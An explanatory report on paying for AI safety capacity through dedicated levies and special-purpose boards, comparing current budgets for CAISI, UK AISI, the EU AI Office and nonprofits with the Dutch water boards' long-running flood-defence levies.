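# Funding AI safety capacity through dedicated levies and special-purpose boards

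## What are dedicated levies and special-purpose boards, and why use them?

A dedicated levy is a compulsory charge whose proceeds the law reserves for a stated purpose. A special-purpose board is a public body with one task, its own governing members and usually its own income. The two are often combined. Landowners behind a dike, for example, pay a yearly levy to a board that spends it on the dike and has no other task. The Dutch water boards are the best-known case. Lawmakers have recently proposed levies on AI developers as well, to fund AI safety capacity, meaning the staff, computing power, data and legal access needed to evaluate AI systems, record incidents and track the chips used to train them.

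Dikes, hazard monitoring and safety supervision are hard to fund because everyone shares the protection, the upkeep must be paid for every year, and hardly anybody notices that it has gone unpaid until the protection fails.

### Why upkeep gets skipped

Economists call this sort of protection a public good because one person's use of it leaves no less for others, and nobody can exclude people who have not paid. A dike that keeps the sea off one farm also keeps it off the neighbour's. The neighbour does best by free-riding, or letting others pay, and if enough people reason that way, the dike never gets built even though they all want it. *The Earmarking of Government Revenue* (McCleary, 1991), a review of World Bank experience, discusses a second difficulty, which is that people have no reason to reveal what a public good is worth to them, especially when the answer might set their tax bill.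 No market price therefore shows how much dike to build, so some authority has to choose an amount and make people pay for it.

A compulsory levy raises money, but it does not ensure that anyone spends the money on maintenance. Suppose that skipping one year's maintenance saves 10 but adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a loss of 1,000 for the next 30 years. The extra expected loss is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 per year, so the public loses 30 in expectation to save 10. An official with four years left in office who considers only those years sees an expected loss of 4 against a saving of 10. Even if future losses are discounted, skipping maintenance leaves the public worse off unless the discount rate is above roughly 9 percent a year.

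If the official skips all four years, the savings are 40. The expected losses are 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 within the term and 120 to the public over the decades. An official could make this choice without being corrupt or stupid, because the extra chance of a disaster during the term is only about 1 percent. The official leaves office with savings of 40 and nothing visibly wrong 99 times in 100.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US disasters, government spending and election returns. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for preparedness spending, although it estimated that $1 of preparedness was worth about $15 in avoided future damage. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the inference that voters do not care about prevention. In national surveys,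 it found large majorities for more prevention spending, even if it meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. It also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures. The paper suggests that relief follows a newsworthy event while prevention gets little publicity, and it cites research showing that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief.

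Survey answers about hypothetical candidates are weaker evidence than election returns, but the ballot measures were real votes, and Healy and Malhotra did not measure preferences. The two findings are compatible, since people can vote for protection when it is on the ballot and still fail to notice in later years whether anyone is maintaining it. A dedicated levy is meant to keep protection funded during those years.

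### Earmarks, trust funds and fees

Governments ordinarily pool their taxes, and the legislature grants permission to spend them, called an appropriation, usually one year at a time. *Managing Public Money*, the rulebook of Britain's finance ministry, HM Treasury, requires departments to get Treasury approval and new authority from Parliament before they carry unspent money into the next year. A body funded this way usually has to seek permission again each year, even if it plans to hire specialists or build equipment over five years.

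Earmarking, called hypothecation in Britain, reserves a particular revenue for a particular use. *Hypothecated funding for health and social care* (Murray, 2018) distinguishes full hypothecation, where the reserved tax pays for all of a service, from partial hypothecation, where it tops up money from general taxation. A trust fund is a government account that records money reserved for a purpose. The name can mislead, because the government can spend the balance of some trust funds freely but needs a further vote to spend from others.

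A user fee is a charge for a service that the payer receives, such as issuing a passport, and normally covers what the service costs. A levy may give the payer nothing in particular in return. One example in the Treasury's rulebook is payments for licences from statutory regulators, which normally count as taxation and which a government may justify by the wider public interest. Social contributions such as National Insurance fall between taxes and fees, and give the payer a claim to later benefits. They make up around 20 percent of UK government income, against around 70 percent for taxes, according to the Office for National Statistics (2019). A British charge that exceeds the cost of a service, or has no clear link to one, normally counts as a tax. It then needs an explicit decision by ministers and specific authority in statute, and the Treasury is wary of letting anyone reserve the proceeds.

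Earmarks also differ in how well their revenue indicates the need for spending. McCleary calls an earmark strong when the people who pay are clearly the people who benefit. A liquor tax for schools is a weak one, because the amount people drink is no useful guide to how much education a country should have.

### The case for reserving the money

Economists of the early twentieth century mostly disliked earmarking because it restricts whoever draws up the budget. The American economist James Buchanan reframed the argument in *The Economics of Earmarked Taxes* (1963) by taking the viewpoint of a voter who both pays for services and uses them. Earmarking lets this voter choose an amount of each service separately, each with its own tax, while general financing offers one tax and one bundle in proportions that somebody else has fixed, as if a shop sold sugar only together with gasoline.

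Buchanan worked this through for fire and police protection. Take a voter who, choosing separately, would want $16 of fire protection and $24 of police. If the budget office splits its money 40 to 60 between the two, the voter supports the same $40 in total and bundling does no harm. If the office splits the money evenly, the voter supports about $45 and is worse off, with more fire protection and less policing than they wanted at a higher total cost. If the split is 30 to 70, the voter supports only about $35. Bundling can push spending up or down, depending on which service the split favours and how sensitive demand for each is to its price. Buchanan's case for earmarking is therefore that people can judge a service on its merits when it has its own tax, not that earmarks raise more money.

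But earmarks often do help to raise money. A voter who would pay for dikes may refuse a general tax rise, expecting the proceeds to go elsewhere. McCleary credits Buchanan and the economist Charles Goetz with showing that an earmark can overcome this resistance because it commits the tax to its purpose. In a 2017 British survey that Murray reports, 61 percent of respondents backed higher taxes for the health service, and 35 percent wanted a separate tax for it. The health organisation Resolve to Save Lives (2026) says that in practice the alternative to an earmarked health tax is often no health tax.

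Debates about dedicated levies often appeal to two principles of fairness. Under the benefit principle, the people who gain from a service pay for it. Colombian cities apply this to new streets and sewers. Officials draw a zone around the project, estimate how much the land inside will rise in value, and divide the cost among the owners accordingly. Under the polluter-pays principle, the people who create a danger pay for controlling it. Smith and Hellowell (2023), in *Managing the politics of earmarked health taxes*, describe a similar argument from Romanian health officials, that buyers of harmful products should contribute more to health care. For AI, the polluter-pays principle supports a levy on developers, while the benefit principle would support a charge on everyone whom safety testing protects. Neither principle strictly requires an earmark, because a government can charge either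 group and put the money into its general budget.

The last argument is that a levy can help protect funding over time. Under yearly appropriations, the official in the dike example can neglect the dike by leaving a line out of the budget. If a statute reserves a levy for the dike, somebody has to repeal the levy, freeze the fund or divert the money, and opponents can see it happen. McCleary describes Colombia's earmarks as partly a way to commit governments to continuing certain work through long periods of political violence. The commitment is weak if a government can break it with few consequences. Ghana temporarily froze its road fund when money was tight, and Mali diverted its own to other uses. In Zaire, the government and public enterprises stopped paying their fuel bills, which included the tax that funded the roads.

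### The finance ministries' case against

According to the Treasury's rulebook, new taxes to pay for new spending are "rarely acceptable" because ministers do not want to compromise their future freedom to make decisions. The objections have substance, though they probably also partly reflect the ministry's wish to protect its own power.

Governments cannot move earmarked money when circumstances change. Murray notes that the more of the budget they earmark, the harder it becomes to get through a recession, since all the cuts must fall on the rest. The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, gives an example from the 2010s, when funding per student rose at universities but fell by 14 percent at further education colleges and by 9 percent at schools. Earmarks are also hard to remove. In Colombia, the earmarked share of national revenue rose from 11 percent in 1970 to 28 percent in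 1986. Official inquiries recommended pruning the earmarks in 1981 and abolishing them in 1986, but by 1991 the government had done little about either recommendation and had added a few small earmarks.

Revenue from an earmarked tax also doesn't track need. A boom can raise the yield of a health tax when people need no more care than before, and hospitals learn of a shortfall only at the end of the year, after they have paid salaries. The Institute for Government, another think tank, points to a more gradual problem, which is that most major taxes grow roughly with the economy while an ageing population's need for care grows faster. Patricia Hewitt, then a Treasury minister, gave the House of Commons the orthodox view that governments generally set spending by need and not by the source of the revenue (Hansard, 1998). But if ministers top up a fund whenever it runs short, the earmark no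 longer determines how much is spent. With a partial earmark, nobody can tell after the first year what the government would have spent without the reserved tax, which led Paul Johnson, director of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, to call partial earmarks "inevitably dishonest and a fraud".

The third objection concerns democratic control. A yearly vote obliges ministers to defend each programme against its rivals, and money that bypasses the vote escapes that scrutiny. In Turkey, funds outside the main budget grew from the equivalent of 8 percent of central government revenue in 1983 to more than 20 percent in 1987, with no central authority supervising them. McCleary reports that at one point one fund was taxing agricultural exports while another subsidised them at the same rate. Legislatures may also adopt earmarks to win votes. In the model in *Earmarked Taxation* (1999), a parliament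 that seeks votes chooses earmarks more readily than one that seeks the general welfare, and gets them at an inefficiently high cost. *The broken bridge of public finance* adds that legislators can use an earmark as a smokescreen, paying for a popular service with the reserved tax while quietly moving the general revenue it replaces to something else.

Buchanan, defending earmarked taxes, later argued that their traditional critics had tacitly assumed an undemocratic political system in which a wise authority would always spend flexible money well. General budgets are also less flexible than the critics assume, because debt interest and social insurance come first and programmes are hard to stop once started. Murray points out that British health spending swung between scarcity and plenty for decades under the discretion that the Treasury defends. Nick Macpherson, who ran the Treasury's civil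 service until 2016, came to support earmarking for health after he left.

For a small protective body, the most serious objection is the mismatch between income and need. A levy whose rate was chosen for convenience will leave the body short of money in some years and with too much in others. Rigidity is less of a concern because it matters in proportion to size, and a safety inspectorate takes a tiny share of British public spending, while health takes more than 15 percent. Audits and a fixed review date can partly restore control.

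A known way to avoid the mismatch is to settle the cost of the work first and then set the levy to cover it. McCleary finds this approach in local government, including special districts for water, sewerage and schools, and counts such districts among the successes in a generally poor record. Someone has to keep setting the cost and the levy, however, so the funding is less automatic than an earmark's supporters would like. The people who pay for these districts are also largely the people who benefit, and they can vote on the result, an advantage that is hard to reproduce elsewhere.

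McCleary concludes that earmarking does not work well for pure public goods, because taxpayers will not reveal what the goods are worth to them. For dikes and safety testing, this is mainly a reason not to set the level of protection according to how much a tax raises. It is a weaker objection to reserving the money once a legislature has decided the amount.

### Four questions and three ways to fail

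A name such as "levy" or "trust fund" is a poor guide to how an arrangement will work, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each one.

1. Who pays? The answer may be the people whom the body protects, the people who create the risk, or taxpayers at large. It settles who has a motive to fight the charge, and who will expect something in return for it.
2. Who collects? A board that sends its own bills does not have to wait for a ministry to pass the money on. In Britain the Treasury sometimes lets regulators keep the fees they charge, and sometimes does not.
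3. Who decides on the spending? Some of Turkey's funds had their own boards. Others were merely accounts at the central bank, with the cabinet setting their policies and budgets.
4. Who can stop or divert the money? This could be a legislature, a court or a finance minister short of cash, and the important detail is how openly they would have to do it.

Capture is one of three recurring failures. It occurs when a public body serves the interests of those it supervises, or of its funders, instead of the public. The risk is clearest when an industry pays for its own inspectors, but a body whose funding depends on a minister's goodwill also has a funder to please.

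A body is underfunded when its income does not cover the task the law gives it. This can happen when inflation erodes a levy fixed in money terms, or when money in the fund is diverted to other uses. A less visible cause is substitution, where the legislature cuts general funding as the earmarked money arrives, so total spending rises by less than the levy brings in.

Mission drift is a body's gradual shift of money and attention away from its original task, and it can happen even when the body is well funded. By the 1980s the World Bank would accept a road fund only on strict conditions, including that all the money go to maintenance. New construction is more visible to voters than repairs, and McCleary doubted that even the maintenance condition would hold, because it is hard to be sure that repairs will come first.

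## How is AI safety capacity paid for now?

As of late 2026, governments pay for most AI safety capacity out of yearly budgets, and donors pay for much of the rest. Levies are rare, although New York's RAISE Act provides for a levy on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Few funders have made a binding promise of money beyond the next year or two.

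### What the money buys

Evaluation bodies test what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. To measure hacking skill, testers might build a practice network with known weaknesses, give the model hours to attack it and record how far it gets. To test its safeguards, they might try to persuade the model to help with an attack it is supposed to refuse. The best-funded specialist evaluator is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing and research body. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, published in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister said UK AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two Anthropic models then unavailable worldwide.

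This work needs specialist staff, computing power and secure access to models before release. Most of these staff could earn more elsewhere. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with bringing top technical people into government on lower salaries than the private sector pays.

Computing power is a growing expense. A model often gets further with more time and more attempts, so a tester who runs out of money may record a failure where a well-funded attacker would succeed. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). The tests are also getting longer. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every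 five months since late 2024 (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). At that rate, tasks become about five times as long over a twelve-month budget period. Cheaper computing offsets some of this, but last year's testing costs still don't reliably predict next year's.

Incident databases need much less computing power but more sustained human work. Editors have to collect reports of AI systems causing harm or nearly doing so, merge duplicates, check the facts, and reclassify old entries when the categories change. Most of the cost is upkeep, as with a dike, and a database that loses its editors can stay online for years while becoming less useful.

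Compute monitoring means tracking where advanced AI chips are and how much computing power developers use for large training runs. It requires licensing officers, investigators to check whether chips reached the buyer named on the paperwork, and secure records of commercially sensitive information.

### The United States

Congress funds the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The deal Congress reached for fiscal 2026, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million to expand that work through CAISI, so it guarantees CAISI no minimum.

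The president has requested another $16.053 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027, which would bring its budget to $27 million, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a July hearing. About $11 million of the increase is for evaluating American and foreign systems. Another $5 million is for publishing evaluations of frontier models and "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". The increase would also support 34 new AI posts. It works out to about $470,000 a post, so a good part of the money would presumably go on computing and other costs besides pay.

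The same request would cut NIST's total budget by 54 percent. Two-thirds of the cut comes from ending one-off projects that Congress had added, so it is less drastic than it looks, but CAISI would still be growing while NIST's overall budget fell.

Congress has been working separately on a law to make CAISI permanent. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. The chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill.

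An authorization sets up a programme and states how much Congress may later provide. Congress must then appropriate the money separately, and it can provide less than the authorized amount or nothing, so even the $100 million amendment would not by itself have paid for any tests.

The House Science Committee was more willing to add to CAISI's work than to its funding. According to its record of the session, the committee passed amendments by voice vote that would have CAISI develop standards for AI agents, include research on explaining how models work, and assess trends in AI systems that do AI research autonomously. Obernolte withdrew an amendment that would have let CAISI hire as many technical experts as its duties required. If the bill became law in this form, CAISI could end up underfunded.

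CAISI still has no settled budget for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The House bill provides $725 million for NIST's research outside local projects, $119 million less than in 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The Senate bill provides $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes the funding levels as unsettled. Stopgaps normally hold agencies near the previous year's rate and keep them from starting new work. CAISI can therefore hardly plan on the 34 posts meant for this fiscal year, which is already more than two months old.

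CAISI has problems besides money. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. The same wire story, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes the division as "tiny", with no permanent leader, and says that it has stopped publishing its research. A levy alone would not have prevented any of this, because an administration that directs the staff can redirect them whoever pays their salaries. That protection would have to come from a board with its own governing members, the other half of the arrangement.

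The closest thing the United States has to a funded body for compute monitoring is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Congress raised its budget by 25 percent to $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had lobbied for more. The group cites reports that underfunding had contributed to widespread smuggling of controlled chips into China. The Senate bill for 2027 would provide $414.2 million, a further 76 percent increase. However, these budgets cover every kind of controlled export, and tracking where chips go does not show what is being trained on them.

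### The United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is much better funded. It reports a budget of £66 million a year, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, and more than 100 technical staff. It can also mobilise over £15 million in grants for outside researchers and has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. That access is very useful to a testing body, but it depends on a separate programme that a government could cut without changing the institute's own budget.

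The institute also claims "long-term resourcing commitments", but these are promises by ministers, and Parliament still approves the money each year. Until 2026 the money went through the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which sought £917.8 million for day-to-day spending and £15.2 billion for capital in 2026–27. UK AISI's £66 million is about 0.4 percent of that total. Because the sum is so small, a friendly minister can easily protect it, but an unfriendly one could cut it with little effect on the rest of the department and little notice outside the field.

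The government then abolished the department. By September 2026, when a Commons committee wrote to the minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026), Narayan held a post in both the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The £66 million figure predates this change. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, chair of a different Commons committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but gave no new budget for the institute. Such reorganisations do not necessarily reduce a body's funding, but they make it depend on new officials, who did not make the old promises and have other demands on the budget.

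UK AISI also has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. The institute's budget had not changed, but during that time it could not count on doing the testing that ministers most valued.

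*Guardrails for growth*, a report published in November 2026 by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this dependence on goodwill among ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The committee says that the institute "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access to models nor action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Other gaps include the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to halt a release. The committee wants the government to keep and resource its expertise, but most of the ten gaps concern legal powers, which funding cannot replace.

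Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to also help build a British industry of private AI testers. They acknowledge that this goes beyond its remit as a security research body and would need a political decision. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff. An institute that used the same people to promote an industry and test models would be at risk of the mission drift described earlier.

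### The European Union and international bodies

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission demand information from developers, evaluate their models and impose fines, which are legal powers that UK AISI lacks. Developers must also notify the Commission when they train a model with more computing power than a set threshold. This is a form of compute monitoring, and developers pay the reporting costs.

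The EU budget funds the AI Office. It follows seven-year spending plans, so the office can plan further ahead than CAISI can. Parliament and the member states still agree a budget each year, though, and the office competes for staff with the rest of the Commission. Its duties are harder to cancel than its funding, because ending them would require amending the AI Act.

Other governments have copied the British model. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton (2025) announced an institute inside the Australian government to assess new AI capabilities and advise regulators. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten countries besides Britain with organisations of this kind.

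The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incident monitor. Its software scans news reports from around the world and sorts them into incidents. Member governments fund the OECD's work through two-year budgets. Automation keeps the monitor's cost down, but it will miss incidents that journalists don't report, including most failures that a developer discovers privately.

### Donors and developers

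A small nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs the AI Incident Database with grants and volunteers. Members of the public submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors decide which ones describe a new incident. This is cheap and independent of government, but it depends on a few people staying committed. Government funding isn't guaranteed to last either. In 2025, the federal contract for CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, nearly lapsed.

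The House Science Committee has also approved a bill for a national database at NIST of AI flaws. Reporting would be voluntary, so even a fully funded database could miss the worst failures.

METR, a California nonprofit that measures how long and difficult a task AI systems can complete on their own, is probably the best-known private evaluator. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools money from large donors. METR has said that it does not take payment from developers for evaluating their models, although it has accepted free access and computing credits from them. This policy removes the most obvious reason to please developers, but METR still has a weaker one because they could withdraw the free access.

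The AI Safety Fund, by contrast, openly uses developers' money. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the fund in 2023 with more than $10 million from those companies and several philanthropists. The fund makes grants to outside researchers, including for work on evaluations. Unlike a levy, the companies' contributions are voluntary, so they do not have to refill the fund when it runs out.

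The table sets out who could end each arrangement.

| Body | Who pays | Sum | Length of commitment | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | US Congress | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | One year | Congress |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | US Congress | $235 million in fiscal 2026, for all export controls | One year | Congress |
| UK AISI | UK taxpayers | £66 million a year | Yearly votes, with longer-term promises | Ministers or Parliament |
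| EU AI Office | EU budget | Part of the Commission's spending | Yearly budgets within a seven-year plan | European Parliament and member states |
| OECD incident monitor | Member governments | Part of the OECD's spending | Two years | Member governments |
| AI Incident Database | Donors and volunteers | Small grants and unpaid time | Grant by grant | Donors, or the volunteers themselves |
| METR | Donors | About $17 million from one award in 2024 | Grant by grant | Donors |
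| AI Safety Fund | Developers and philanthropists | More than $10 million at launch, not per year | One-off | Contributors, by not refilling it |

### How the sums compare with developers' spending

The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. CAISI's $10 million would have covered about 18 hours of that spending, UK AISI's whole budget about six days, and Obernolte's $100 million about a week. Developers' spending has grown a lot since then.

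The gap between testing bodies' budgets and developers' spending is large, but it doesn't show how much a testing body needs. Food inspectors, for example, spend less than supermarkets. A better measure is what it costs to run the tests properly and hire people who can interpret the results. Budgets also look tight on that measure, because testers buy the same chips as developers and recruit from the same small group of people. If developers give their models more computing power to work with, testers also need more to find out what the models can do.

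### The case for the present arrangement

The one real advantage of yearly budgets and donations is speed. The British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into UK AISI that November. DSIT reported in its 2025–26 annual report that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. A levy would have needed a statute, a definition of who pays and someone to collect the money, and ministers might still have been consulting on it when the first of those models came out. Donors can move even faster than governments because they don't need a vote to approve their spending.

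The flexibility of yearly budgets has also been useful. When Obernolte withdrew his amendment, he admitted that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". A levy set in 2023 would have been based on a guess about the number of models, the length of tests and the cost of computing, and the guess would probably have been wrong. Yearly budgets let a government correct such mistakes. This is a better argument for them than the Treasury's general dislike of earmarks, because the uncertainty here is unusually large.

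But a levy can have an adjustable rate, and CAISI's experience suggests that yearly budgets are not always quick. The president, the committee chairman and the bill's sponsor all wanted to give CAISI more money in 2026, but by early December its budget for the year was still not settled. Britain moved faster, largely because the prime minister at the time wanted it to. The government testing bodies are only about three years old, and political interest in AI has been high for most of that time, so they have not yet had to keep their funding through a long period when voters have stopped paying attention and a minister needs to find savings.

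## How have the Dutch water boards kept flood defences funded?

Dutch water boards have collected charges for dikes since the thirteenth century, through wars, depressions and long periods without a serious flood. The 21 remaining boards set their own rates and are levying about €4.6 billion in 2026, which covers nearly all their costs. This funding has been unusually reliable, but it has not always paid for high enough dikes, and the current national programme to strengthen them is well behind the pace it needs.

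### From thousands of boards to 21

In the early centuries, a farmer often had to maintain a stretch of dike in person. Under a custom known as spade law, a farmer who could not keep up the work stuck a spade in the dike and left, and whoever pulled it out took over the land and the duty. Boards gradually replaced this labour with money payments. By the mid-nineteenth century there were about 3,500 boards, many of them tiny. *Water Governance* (Havekes, Koster and colleagues, 2017), a handbook from the boards' own association, lists about 2,650 boards in 1950, including more than 300 in the province of Zeeland.

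On 1 February 1953 a storm surge broke through the dikes of the south-western Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. Government engineers had been warning since the 1930s that many of those dikes were too low. The local water boards had their own levies, but a board with a few hundred payers could not rebuild a sea dike, and the state was busy with postwar reconstruction. The flood happened largely because the levies were too small for the task and nobody made up the difference.

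The flood put an end to many small boards. More merged after 1970, when the boards took on water quality and had to build expensive sewage works, and again when the government wanted a single board to handle all water tasks in each area. Zeeland now has one board.

The Dutch Constitution provides for water boards, and a 1992 act, the Waterschapswet, sets out their tasks, their governing bodies and their power to tax. The provinces supervise the boards and draw their boundaries, but a province must leave water management to the boards unless that would be incompatible with managing the water well, so it cannot simply take over the dikes. Unlike a municipality, which can shift its attention between schools, parks and policing, a water board deals only with water, although five in the west also look after roads.

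### The budget comes first, then the rates

Every autumn, a water board's executive estimates the cost of the next year's tasks and proposes rates to cover it. The general board, most of whose members are elected, then decides. At Zuiderzeeland, the board for the reclaimed land of Flevoland, the executive proposed raising the bill for a family that owns its home from €503.53 in 2026 to €551.43 in 2027, with a vote due on 26 November (Omroep Flevoland, *Kosten waterschap stijgen fors, belasting moet opnieuw worden verhoogd*, 2026). It also expects revenue from its main levy to grow by 7 to 11 percent a year from 2028 to 2031.

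*Waterschapsbelastingen 2026*, published by the boards' association, the Unie van Waterschappen, explains the taxes that make up this year's total. The water system levy raises €2.45 billion for dikes, water levels and clean surface water. The treatment levy raises €2.08 billion for cleaning the wastewater that reaches the sewers. A pollution levy on anyone who discharges wastewater straight into open water raises €15 million. The five boards with roads raise another €62 million for those roads.

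A board divides the water system levy by first setting the percentage that each of four groups will pay: residents, owners of buildings, owners of nature land, and owners of other land without buildings, mostly farmers. The Unie van Waterschappen's *Modelverordening kostentoedeling 2026*, a model by-law, has one set of blanks for the 2026 and 2027 percentages and another for those from 2028 to 2030. The board then divides each group's share by household, property value or hectare.

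Suppose a board needs €100 million, with residents paying 40 percent and building owners 50 percent. With 300,000 households, each pays €133. If the buildings are worth €150 billion, their owners pay 0.033 percent of the value. If property prices then rise by 10 percent, the rate falls to 0.030 percent and the board still collects €50 million from owners. The boards do lower their rates when values rise and raise them when values fall, so changes in property prices do not affect how much they collect.

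Here is a 2026 bill from Amstel, Gooi en Vecht (AGV), the water board for the Amsterdam area, for a family that lives in a home it owns, worth €370,000. AGV's *Water authority tax rates* lists the first two rates. The treatment levy is charged in pollution units. One unit is the wastewater that one person discharges in an average year, and a household of several people counts as three units.

| Charge | Calculation | Amount |
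|---|---|---|
| Water system levy, as residents | Flat rate per home | €186.85 |
| Water system levy, as owners of a building | 0.017654% × €370,000 | €65.32 |
| Wastewater treatment levy | 3 × €92.79 | €278.37 |
| Total | | €530.54 |

A family renting the same home would pay €465.22, because the owner pays the charge on the building. A farmer in the same area pays €129.65 a hectare, or about €7,780 for 60 hectares, while the owner of a nature reserve pays €5.82 a hectare. More than half of the family's bill is for sewage. Across all the boards, flood defences account for only 12 percent of running costs, compared with 38 percent for wastewater treatment.

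Some of the sharpest changes in what people pay come from how costs are divided among the three groups of owners. Each group's share previously depended on the economic value of its property. Since a reform took effect on 1 January 2026, the shares have been based on the features of the area and the way the board does its work, so that they better reflect how much each group benefits. Depending on the board, bills changed by between −2 and +12 percent for a typical homeowning family and between −11 and +40 percent for a typical farm. Dividing costs by benefit still requires a judgement about how much a pumping station, for example, is worth to a dairy farm and to a nearby village.

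The boards' total revenue has more than doubled in cash terms since 2006, from €2.03 billion to €4.61 billion. Bills rose roughly in line with inflation before 2023 and have risen faster since. Household bills rose by around 6 percent in 2026, when the official inflation forecast was 2.3 percent, and the boards expect an average rise of another 7 percent in 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Waterschapsbelasting opnieuw in de lift* (2026). The boards blame climate change, ageing equipment and stricter rules on sewage. For four years in a row, they have been able to charge more when they thought the work required it. People on low incomes with few savings can apply to have the charge waived.

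### Borrowing against future levies

A board borrows to build a new dike and covers the interest and repayments through its levy over the following decades, so future residents behind the dike help pay for it. For example, a loan of €30 million over 30 years at 3 percent costs about €1.5 million a year. The boards plan to invest an average of €3.3 billion a year from 2026 to 2030, including €1.23 billion a year in flood defences. They could hardly do this without loans, because their total income is €4.6 billion.

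In 1954, the year after the flood, the boards set up a bank, now called NWB Bank. It raises money on the capital markets and lends it to the boards, although they may also borrow elsewhere. Investors who would have little interest in a small rural board can buy bonds from a bank owned by public bodies, and the boards can tax their residents to repay their loans. However, the loans commit future boards to payments they cannot cut, so today's investment plans already determine much of what residents will be billed in the 2040s.

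### Sharing the cost of the biggest dikes

The boards pay for the routine upkeep of their dikes. The primary defences, which hold back the sea, the big lakes and the major rivers, sometimes need rebuilding to meet national standards. Since 2014, the boards and the state have shared the cost of this work through the Flood Protection Programme. The state pays half, all the boards together pay 40 percent from a common pool, and the board that carries out the project pays the last 10 percent. If a sea dike in Friesland needs €100 million of work, the Frisian board pays €10 million itself, and boards on high ground in the south help to pay the pool's €40 million.

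The pool addresses a weakness that the 1953 flood exposed, that the places with the longest dikes don't necessarily have the most taxpayers. But because the pool covers 90 percent of the cost, a board has less reason to look for a cheaper design. The infrastructure ministry has acknowledged that the programme's incentives for efficiency do not always work. The ministry and the boards have agreed to change how they divide project risks.

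The national government now pays half the cost of bringing primary dikes up to standard, but before 2011 it paid all of it. It moved part of the cost to the boards while it was trying to reduce its deficit, so the boards' money clearly replaced state funding rather than adding to it. The boards' independence protected their income from the Treasury, but it also made it convenient for the government to shift costs onto them.

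Since 2017 the law has set a maximum yearly chance of flooding for each stretch of primary dike. The starting point is that nobody behind the dikes should face a risk of dying in a flood greater than 1 in 100,000 a year. In simplified form:

yearly risk of death = chance of a flood × share of people who cannot get away in time × chance that the flood kills someone who stays

If nobody could leave before a flood and it would kill one in a hundred of the people there, the dike could have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year. If nine in ten people could reach safety first, the limit would be 1 in 100. The law sets a stricter standard where a flood could kill many people at once, do great economic damage or disable vital infrastructure.

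These calculations greatly affect spending. In January 2026 the infrastructure minister sent parliament a letter with plans to relax several standards (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, *Stand van zaken op verschillende onderwerpen binnen het waterveiligheidsdomein*, 2026). On the island of Schiermonnikoog the standard would go from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, making most of the planned strengthening unnecessary. The ministry said that earlier assumptions about evacuation had been too cautious and that newer flood models predicted fewer deaths in some places. Regional politicians wanted a separate standard for the islands, but the minister refused, arguing that needlessly strict standards would divert money from dikes that urgently needed work.

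The change may well be right, and the basic limit of 1 in 100,000 still applies. But the government that sets the standard also pays half the cost of meeting it, so it has a motive to conclude that a lower standard is enough. The main safeguards are that the method is the same everywhere, the analyses by the research institute Deltares are public, and the law requires a review every 12 years. A minister who wanted to save money on a dike would at least have to justify it to parliament with arguments about evacuation times.

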